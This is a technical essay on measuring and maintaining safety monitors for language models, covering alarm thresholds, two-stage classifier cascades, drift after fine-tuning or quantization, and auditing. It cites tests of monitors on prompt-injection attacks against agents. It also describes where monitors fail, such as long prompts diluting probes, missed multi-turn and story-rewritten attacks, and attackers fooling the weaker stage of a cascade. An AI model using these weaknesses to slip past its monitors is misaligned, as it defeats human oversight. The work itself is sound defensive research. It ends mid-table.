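Harmful requests to a language model are probably far rarer than sepsis in a hospital. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces mostly false alarms. A monitor with that rate that catches 80% of harmful requests raises 80 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones in a million requests. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $s$ the share of harmful requests caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

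$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, 7.4% of the 1,080 alarms are correct. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 90 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008% with no loss of detection.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low rates. It is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 100%. False-positive rates below 0.1% can add at most 0.001 to that area. A monitor that caught nothing until its false-positive rate reached 5% could still have an AUROC of 0.95. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use a version that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

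### An AUROC of 0.922 and nothing caught

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how a monitor with a good AUROC performs at a fixed threshold. The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the data an AI agent gets from its tools. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After the agent had read the planted text but before it acted, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal.

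The agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any run in which the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe run. Some cases had both safe and unsafe runs, so they could count as both a false alarm and a detection.

One monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. Gao used separate cases to set a threshold for at most 5% false alarms. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 test cases with an unsafe attempt. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than the test cases required. At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, it still raised none and caught only 4 of the 38.

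Other monitors had the opposite problem. At thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, a probe on the last token's activations raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). A count that high would have had a probability of only about 0.2% if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. The false-alarm rate was 20.0% for a monitor that used only visible information, such as the text, and for one that combined this information with the probe.

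False alarm rates also differed between kinds of task. At the 5% setting, the monitor without activations raised false alarms on 2.7% of cases overall but on 14.3% of those in the Slack group.

Gao ran similar tests on three other tasks:

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
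| Whether a model will refuse | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo attacks | Average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Web agent failures | Last-token activations | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both settings, and no monitor achieved it. But the activations were often useful. For example, on high-stakes conversations, adding them to a text classifier raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%.

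A monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the threshold where it will be used. Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at false-positive rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% setting, where detection fell from 72% to 57%.

The AgentDojo result comes from one small model, one type of attack and 38 cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. With none caught, the true detection rate could still be about 9%. None of the monitors used SAE features, but sparse monitors have usually done worse than dense probes on unfamiliar attacks, so there is little reason to expect them to do better here.

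### Repeated chances to be wrong

A monitor that checks a conversation after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false-positive rate of $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has a false alarm rate of $p = 5\%$ and checks are independent, 40% of harmless conversations will trigger a false alarm within ten checks and 64% within twenty. Keeping the rate per conversation to 5% over ten independent checks would require a rate of about 0.5% per check. But checks within one conversation are rarely independent, so with $p = 5\%$ the true rate over ten checks could be anywhere from 5%, if the same conversations trigger every false alarm, to 50%, if no conversation triggers two. Because the builder can't work out the rate per conversation from the rate per check, the threshold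 should be set using the highest score in each harmless conversation.

Sepsis models have the same problem because they score each patient every few minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. With only the peak score from each stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one, when scores were judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

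They consider the first method too generous. It ignores early false alarms in patients who develop sepsis later. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A monitor that stops checking a conversation once a reviewer has cleared it would likewise miss any harmful content that came later.

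### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A builder who wants a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ can run the monitor on $m$ independent harmless cases and flag only scores above the highest one. This can go wrong if all $m$ cases happen to score low. Consider the score that a share $\alpha$ of harmless cases exceed. The chance that none of the $m$ cases exceeds it is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance down to $\delta$, the builder needs

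$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

In the web agent test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify a false-positive rate of even 10%. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which is the only reason its false-positive rate was zero.

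These minimums don't guarantee how many harmful cases the monitor will catch. A larger sample of harmless cases justifies a lower threshold, which catches more harmful ones. With 100 harmless cases on AgentDojo, Gao could use the second-highest score as the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

Hospitals may take months to collect data on thousands of patients, but an AI company has plenty of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,995 live requests contains 0.3 harmful ones on average, so the builder only needs to read the few with the highest scores and remove any that are harmful. The requests must be independent of each other, and 3,000 variations on 50 templates are closer to 50 independent cases than to 3,000. The sample must also resemble the traffic that the monitor will face, which it apparently didn't on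 AgentDojo.

### Two monitors in a row

A monitor's alarm threshold can be much lower if an alarm only sends the request to a second, better classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which works this way. The first stage is a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, though it is dense rather than sparse. The second is a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For escalated exchanges, the final score gives 55% weight to the probe's score and 45% to the classifier's.

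In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of queries, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so a system that refused everything the probe escalated would be unusable.

The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, though Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are almost the same if harmful queries are rare. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refusals were correct, and they don't have a detection rate for live attacks. Their evidence comes from about 198,000 attempts by hired attackers, which turned up one serious weakness.

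The second stage's task is easier because harmful requests make up a larger share of what it receives. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are harmful. The first stage catches 98 of them and wrongly escalates 5% of the harmless requests, so about one in 500 escalated requests is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 originally. If the second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 88 correct alarms and 500 false ones. The builder has to measure that 1% on escalated requests, because the second stage is more likely to flag a harmless request if the first stage escalated it.

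A cascade also saves computation. The earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues gives the cost as

$$\text{cost}_1 + f \times \text{cost}_2$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates. With a nearly free probe and an $f$ of 5%, the total is about a twentieth of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The risk is that the second classifier never sees a request that the first stage misses. An attacker then only has to fool the weaker of the two.

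### Few totals and many ties

A dense probe gives almost every request a different score, so its builder can set the threshold almost anywhere. The phishing table has 13 possible totals. Here are invented results for a million requests, 100 of them phishing:

| Flag totals of | False alarms | Phishing caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 60,000 | 96 |
| 4 or more | 20,000 | 90 |
| 5 or more | 9,000 | 85 |
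| 6 or more | 4,000 | 78 |
| 7 or more | 1,500 | 70 |
| 9 | 200 | 30 |

Suppose the company can handle 1,000 false alarms. Flagging totals of 7 or more produces too many, because 1,300 harmless requests score exactly 7. No combination of items adds up to 8, so the next possible threshold is 9, which produces only 200 false alarms but misses 70 of the 100 phishing requests.

Flagging a random 800 of the 1,300, along with the same share of the phishing requests tied with them, would use the whole budget and catch about 55 phishing requests. But with random choice, an attacker could again get a request through by resending it. The original decimal weights would break some ties, though not always correctly. Of the two combinations that score 7, they give 4.61 to the one typical of real phishing and 4.69 to the worried bank customer's message, so the customer's message would be flagged first.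 A dense probe is probably a better tie-breaker, but then the table would no longer fully explain the decision.

Ties also make it harder to certify a threshold. Gao's rule flags only scores strictly above the threshold, which keeps the guarantee valid when scores are tied. With 2,995 harmless requests and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest total among them. There is about a 45% chance that at least one of them scores 9, the maximum, in which case the monitor can never raise an alarm. With 10,000 harmless requests, the builder could use the fifth-highest total instead, which would reduce the chance of this failure to about 5%.

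Coarse totals matter less in the first stage of a cascade. Flagging totals of 2 or more would escalate 6% of requests, close to the share that Anthropic's probe escalates. This threshold would also catch the phishing request disguised as staff training, which still scores 4. It would miss the four phishing requests that score below 2.

### Putting a price on misses and false alarms

None of this settles which row of the table to choose, because that depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In medicine, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis in 2006 to make that judgement explicit. It starts from the risk $p_t$ at which a doctor would be equally willing to act or to wait. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a $p_t$ of 10%. Finding that cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, so each false positive cancels out a ninth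 of a true positive. The net benefit of a score is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients. A decision curve plots this for a range of values of $p_t$, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

For the phishing monitor, it is easier to skip dividing by $n$ and measure net benefit in phishing requests caught per million. The columns below show the net benefit if catching one phishing request is worth 10, 50, 500 or 10,000 false alarms.

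| Flag totals of | 10 | 50 | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | −5,904 | −1,104 | −24 | 90 |
| 4 or more | −1,910 | −310 | 50 | 88 |
| 5 or more | −815 | −95 | 67 | 84 |
| 6 or more | −322 | −2 | 70 | 78 |
| 7 or more | −80 | 40 | 67 | 70 |
| 9 | 10 | 26 | 30 | 30 |

Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so the company would be better off without the monitor wherever the net benefit is negative. If a flag closes an account, a false alarm does serious harm and the first column may apply, so only a total of 9 is worth acting on. If a flag only triggers a second classifier that takes little compute, the last column is more realistic and the best threshold is 2.

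People don't have to agree on exactly how many false alarms they would accept to catch one phishing request. Flagging totals of 7 or more is the best choice for any number between about 33 and 312. The same calculation can compare a points table with a dense probe at the number the company has chosen, which AUROC can't do.

Clinicians usually act on every patient whose predicted risk is above $p_t$, so a badly calibrated score loses net benefit even if it ranks patients well. If the company accepts 50 false alarms to catch one phishing request, $p_t$ is about 2%. In the invented traffic, 3% of requests that score 7 are phishing, so flagging them is worthwhile. But if the company corrected the table's percentages only for prevalence, the table would show a risk of 0.07% for a score of 7 and 0.28% for a score of 9. The company would then flag nothing and lose a net benefit of 40.

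The hardest number to choose is how much weight to give a miss when the harm could be catastrophic. Gao gives a similar formula for net benefit but didn't measure the burden of reviews or wrongly blocked actions. Companies still set this weight implicitly whenever they choose a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It expected many false positives, but made each one less disruptive by sending the blocked requests to a less capable model.

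## Rechecking the monitor after deployment

A threshold that works well on this month's traffic may work badly a year later. Many medical risk scores have the same problem. They still rank patients well after years of use, but their predicted probabilities become less accurate, which statisticians call calibration drift.

### Calibration drift in hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models that predict which hospital patients will develop sudden kidney damage. They built the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on each of the next nine years. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but all seven models came to overestimate risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the incidence of kidney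 damage had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%.

The overestimation kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. A points table is a regression, so it may need correcting more often than a complex model. The type of regression matters, though. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that used data from the same hospitals, found that a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights drifted about as little as a random forest when predicting deaths.

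EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. Its developers used data on operations up to 1995, after which surgery became safer. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

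Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*, revised the score's items and refitted its weights with new data on 22,381 patients from 43 countries. A new intercept alone would have corrected the average risk, but some of the items were out of date. For example, the old score identified unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain, by whether the patient was receiving nitrates through a drip. Among patients whose data the team had held back, the new score predicted that 3.95% would die, and 4.18% did.

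A monitor can likewise need a new intercept or new items. To choose the right repair, its builder has to find out whether the traffic has changed, the monitored model has changed, or the monitor's own decisions have distorted the evidence.

### Longer inputs

The best-documented change in traffic is an increase in prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. They then tested the probes on such requests hidden before, after or inside large codebases. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

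| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weight for each token) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Trained with attention, then highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then the highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

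The plain average fails because a 100-token request is only about 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Attention gives relevant tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant ones can still outweigh them. Using only the highest-scoring individual tokens avoids this dilution but causes false alarms on long texts. The windowed probe compromises by averaging over ten tokens, which limits the effect of one stray token, and then taking the highest window's score, which the rest of the document can't dilute.

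An ordinary attention probe did about as well when the team trained it on long prompts, but this training took 22 times the resources. Google used the findings when it put probes into Gemini.

A points table that counts an item if its feature is active anywhere in the text is closest to the fourth row and probably has the same weakness. It may also add up points from unrelated passages, such as a request for a password on page 3 and an urgent deadline on page 300. The builder could instead total the points for each passage and use the highest total, but would then have to set a new threshold. Nobody appears to have tested this with SAE features.

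Traffic can change in ways other than length. The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. A monitor that does well on long prompts therefore still needs testing on other new kinds of traffic.

### Updates to the monitored model

Companies also change the model that the monitor reads. They may quantize it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory, or fine-tune it, which means training it further. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

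Duan tested how these updates affect dense probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were for harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained each probe on the original model, froze it, and tested it on the same texts before and after an update. With 12 kinds of update, six layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 results. (Some quantized versions of Gemma weren't available.)

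| Update | Results | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the original weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
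| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 results come from only 21 updated models, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent results. But the difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both models. Merging the LoRA weights made almost no difference, which suggests that the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the company runs them.

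Monitors for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of results, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for requests to refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data from text, which may partly explain why the personal data monitors were so fragile. But the refusal monitors remained fairly stable even when the fine-tuning was about refusals, so a builder can't predict which monitors will fail from the purpose of the fine-tuning alone.

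The losses were larger at a strict threshold. Across all updates, the high-stakes monitors lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of cases they caught fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points.

The information that the probes needed had usually survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to a different direction in the activations, which makes it possible to repair a probe without new labels. The builder runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations $x'$ into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe then computes

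$$s = w_0 + w \cdot (A x')$$

Duan tried this on 216 combinations of monitor and update. Of these, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them by a lenient criterion: a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. Recovery was usually much better than that. For example, the monitors for personal data reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861 after repair, compared with 0.855 before the updates. To use this method, a company has to save the old model's activations on a set of prompts before retiring that model.

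### Stale dictionaries

Updating the model can make a dense probe's weights stale. In a sparse monitor, it can also make the dictionary stale, because the SAE's encoder was trained on the old activations. After fine-tuning, the feature for "asks for login details" might stay off when someone asks for a password, and giving the item more points wouldn't help. The feature might also start responding to something else, which would make its label wrong even though the printed table would stay the same.

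Early evidence suggested that dictionaries still work well after a model is fine-tuned. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs from a base model to its chat version. Replacing the chat model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat model itself. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that such a replacement added 0.863 to the prediction loss of the base Gemma-2-2B and 0.886 to that of the chat version. However, both tests measured the dictionary as a whole, while a points table depends on a few particular features.

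Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) also tested small sets of features in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained two language models for five rounds, each time on text written by the model's previous version, and trained copies on the same amount of real text for comparison. The original SAE reconstructed the self-trained models' activations worse than the copies' activations, and the gap grew over the rounds. Training the SAE further on the new activations removed most of this gap.

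But in Pythia-160M, the smaller model, classifiers with one, two or five features still did worse than in the copy trained on real text. Classifiers that used all the features did about as well in both. The information was still in the dictionary but spread over more features.

A simplified SAE shows how this can happen. Let the columns of $W$ be the directions of its features, all at right angles, and let $Q$ be a rotation. A new dictionary $W' = WQ$ gives the same reconstruction, because

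$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

The retrained dictionary's features are mixtures of the old ones. A table that uses only five features usually can't undo the mixing, whereas a classifier that uses all of them can do so by changing its weights. A builder who retrains a dictionary and checks only its reconstruction could therefore miss a serious loss of accuracy in the table.

In Gemma-2-2B, the larger model, training the SAE further mostly repaired the small classifiers too. The original SAE held up well at layer 5, less well at layer 12 and worst at layer 19, which is a reason to avoid late layers if the model will change often. Training a model only on its own text is an extreme kind of update, and Gupte and colleagues ran each series of updates only once. Repeating Duan's fine-tuning tests with a sparse monitor would be more relevant, but nobody appears to have done this.

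Quantization may also be riskier for sparse monitors than for dense ones. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to different precisions and compared each feature's activations on the same text before and after. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

| Precision of weights | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
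|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 bits | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 bits | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 bits | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 bits | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 7 bits, the model appeared to improve by this measure, although almost a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. A table of five features picked at random would have about a 64% chance of including at least one with such a change at 7 bits, and about a 4% chance at 8 bits.

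These numbers probably exaggerate the danger for a real monitor. Duan used simple rounding, and companies often use better methods. Features with strong peak activations were also much more likely to survive, with 92% of the strongest quarter surviving at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the weakest. Since a table has few features, the builder can check each one directly.

Some companies also prune models by deleting weights, and the method matters. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, removed half the weights of a small Gemma model. Deleting the smallest weights cut the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. A monitor that depended on the lost activations would miss requests it used to catch. With a more careful method called Wanda, the old dictionary still explained almost 98% of the variation in the activations.

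Duan's label-free repair might work for sparse monitors too. The builder would apply the matrix before the encoder:

$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}} A x' + b_{\text{enc}})$$

If the mapped activations were close enough to the old ones, the features, labels and points could all stay the same. This is also untested, and because an SAE feature switches on at a cut-off, small errors in the map could flip items near the cut-off.

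### Monitors that work on several models

Another approach is to build a monitor that doesn't depend on one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how similar it is to a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector $g$, then measure the angle between the new text $x$ and each anchor $a_i$:

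$$r_i = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

The monitor is a linear probe on these angles. To move it to another model, the builder runs the anchors through that model and leaves the probe's weights unchanged. This requires no labels from the new model.

On BeaverTails, a set of prompts for safety research, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model it came from and an average of 0.864 on other models. On real chatbot conversations, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. Bakker and Louizos also found that the probes lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when they fine-tuned the model. But their test used the same dataset as Duan's refusal monitors, which were the monitors least affected by updates. A harder test would use monitors for personal data.

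Transfer to an unfamiliar model family sometimes failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUROC was only 0.575 on BeaverTails, although unsafe replies were so rare that this figure is very uncertain. Probes that predict whether a model will answer a maths problem correctly scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.785, so the model did contain the information, but the transferred probe couldn't detect it. A company can therefore use a transferred monitor temporarily from the day it switches models, but it still needs labelled tests.

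A portable probe has hundreds of weights, so it is no easier to read than a dense one. It might be more useful as a backup while the builder repairs a points table.

### When acting on a score changes the evidence

In medicine, a correct prediction can look wrong because doctors acted on it. Suppose a score correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of death without treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent half of the 200 expected deaths. Only 10% of the patients die, so the score appears to have predicted twice the true risk. If a statistician refits it to these patients, the new score will give similar patients a 10% risk, and doctors may stop giving the treatment that prevented the other deaths. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

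The reverse can also happen, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) warn in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients may die, and the deaths will seem to confirm the prediction.

This is less of a problem for a monitor that judges requests, because reviewers can still read a blocked request and decide whether it was phishing. But some monitors predict what an AI agent is about to do. If the system stops the agent, nobody finds out whether the alarm was correct.

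A more common problem is that people review only flagged cases, so they learn how many alarms were false but not how many attacks the monitor missed. Refitting the monitor on these reviews can make it worse. Suppose the company flags totals of 6 or more on the phishing table. Impersonation and urgency add up to only 5 points, so every flagged request includes the login item. The reviews therefore provide no evidence about how many points that item deserves. A procedure that favours short tables would drop it, although it is the most important item.

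Attackers who notice which messages get blocked can reword them to avoid detection. The number of alarms then falls, just as it would if the attackers had given up. The company can tell which has happened only by looking at traffic that the monitor didn't flag.

### How many unflagged requests to review

In the invented traffic used to set the alarm threshold, a million requests contained 100 phishing attempts, and flagging totals of 6 or more caught 78 of them. The other 22 were among 995,922 unflagged requests, or about one in 45,000. If reviewers read a random sample of unflagged requests, they can estimate the number of missed attacks:

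$$\text{missed} = \text{attacks found in sample} \times \frac{\text{all unflagged requests}}{\text{requests in sample}}$$

The sample must be very large when attacks are this rare.

| Unflagged requests reviewed | Average number of attacks found | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 136,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 4.5 million | 100 | Almost zero |

If a team reads 10,000 requests and finds no phishing, the monitor could still be missing about 300 attacks per million requests, which would mean it catches only about a fifth of all phishing. If the team reads 136,000 requests and finds three attacks, the best estimate is that the monitor catches 78% of phishing, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The last row of the table reaches the minimum of 100 to 200 cases that Van Calster and colleagues cite for validating a clinical model.

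Reviewers can find more attacks if they read suspicious requests first. Suppose a dense probe ranks all the unflagged requests, and 15 of the 22 missed attacks are in its top 2,000. Reviewers who read those 2,000 would find 15 attacks, while a random 2,000 would probably contain none. The team should also read a random sample of the rest. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, it counts each attack found as $1/p$ attacks, where $p$ is the chance that a request in that group was chosen for review. Each attack in the top 2,000 counts as one. If the team samples 2,000 of the remaining 993,922 requests, each attack found there counts as about 497.

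This method provides many more examples for retraining, but it doesn't solve the problem of attacks that both monitors miss. Even if the random 2,000 contain no phishing, the remaining requests could include almost 1,500 attacks. A language model could read a much larger random sample and pass anything suspicious to people, although it would miss some attacks too. The company can also send its own test attacks through the system. These quickly show whether the monitor still catches known attacks, but not how it handles attacks nobody at the company has thought of.

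### A maintenance schedule

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updating made calibration slightly worse than leaving the model alone in simulations where the event rate stayed constant. When the event rate changed, the intercept drifted but the slope stayed close to 1. Davis and colleagues therefore advise responding to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on yearly or twice-yearly updates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes such a system for COVID-19 patients. After every 500 patients, it checked calibration on the most recent 2,000 and updated the model only if the error exceeded a limit.

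A monitor may go months without enough confirmed attacks for a check like that, so its builder also needs tests that don't require labels. A simple one is to save a few hundred texts and the features active on each, then run the same texts again after any update. If the features differ, the model or the software around it has changed. If they are the same but an item has become more or less common in live traffic, the traffic has probably changed.

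Technical changes to the software can damage a monitor without anyone noticing. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, found that lost calibration was more closely associated with missing or late data and other signs of changed workflows than with changes in the patients. For a monitor, similar changes might include a new chat format or a limit that cuts off the end of long requests.

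| Event | What to test | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | How often each item is active, and how many requests reach each total | None until the cause is clear |
| Every month | Labelled samples of flagged and unflagged requests | New intercept if the risks are too high or too low overall |
| New product, language or input length | Labelled harmful and harmless requests from the new setting | New threshold, or refitted points |
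| New style of attack | Examples of the attack, including attempts to evade the monitor | Refitted points, possibly with a new item |
| Quantization or pruning | Each item's feature on the saved texts | Often none at 8 bits, otherwise realignment |
| Fine-tuning | Saved texts, then the full labelled test set at the current threshold | Realignment, then refitted points if needed |
| New base model | Everything | New dictionary and new table |

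Correcting the intercept is the right fix when the features and ranking still work but the probabilities are wrong by about the same amount in log-odds at every total. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies it tested, although the choice also depends on how much data is available.

Refitting the points makes sense when each feature still detects what its label describes but the items no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The new training data must include unflagged requests.

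Retraining the dictionary is the last resort, needed when features still fail their tests after realignment and no other features in the dictionary can replace them. Training the existing SAE further takes less work than starting again, but the builder still has to recheck every label and refit the table, since a feature with the same number may now detect something else.

The builder should set the threshold again on fresh harmless requests after any of these repairs except a change to the intercept alone. A company that fine-tunes its model every week may find it too demanding to maintain a points table on this schedule. It could use a realigned dense probe for blocking and return to the table once its features have passed their tests.

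## Auditing a deployed monitor

A company that rechecks its own monitor has an incentive to be satisfied with the result, so customers, regulators and people who have lost an account may want an outsider to test it instead. How much an outside auditor can establish depends mostly on what the company lets them see.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
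|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | Detection and false-positive rates on the auditor's own requests | How close the misses came, and whether another threshold would work better |
| Scores as well | Ranking, calibration and the effect of other thresholds | Why a request got its score |
| Points table as well | Which combinations of items raise an alarm | Whether each item detects what its label describes |
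| Dictionary and activations as well | The accuracy of each item, and whether the running monitor matches its documents | How the company chose its data and its monitor |

Alarms are useful in an audit because they test the whole installed system, including the chat format and any limit that cuts off long requests. But the auditor has to be able to send requests, because a log of past alarms leaves out the attacks the monitor missed.

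Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a single model whether its verdict on a text is arbitrary, because this requires comparing it with other models' verdicts on the same text. Even an auditor with complete access to the monitor therefore still needs the company's records, including the training data, the candidate monitors it rejected and the log of updates.

### Why reading the points table is not an audit

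If the company flags totals of 6 or more, an auditor can work out by hand that only five of the phishing table's 32 combinations of items raise an alarm, and that all five include "asks for login details".

But the table doesn't show whether the login feature works. Suppose two companies print this same table, and the login feature is active on 95% of requests for a one-time code at the first company and 40% at the second. An urgent message from a fake bank that asks for a code scores 9 when the feature is active and 5 when it isn't, so the first company flags 95% of these messages and the second flags 40%.

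Small differences between the document and the software can matter too. Gao found that a saved threshold file would have raised an alarm when a score equalled the threshold, although the rule required a higher score. This changed nothing because no test score equalled the threshold, but ties are common on a points table. In the invented traffic used to set the phishing threshold, changing the rule from "6 or more" to "more than 6" reduces false alarms from 4,000 to 1,500 per million requests.

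### Reporting with TRIPOD+AI

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is medicine's standard list of what the developers of a risk score should disclose. Its 27 items apply to any clinical prediction model, whether regression or neural network, and most of them suit a monitor with little or no change.

| Items | Fit | What to report for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 Title, abstract | Applies | The harm, the monitored model and the kind of traffic |
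| 3–4 Background, objectives | Change | What happens after an alarm, in place of the care pathway, and which groups earlier monitors flagged too often |
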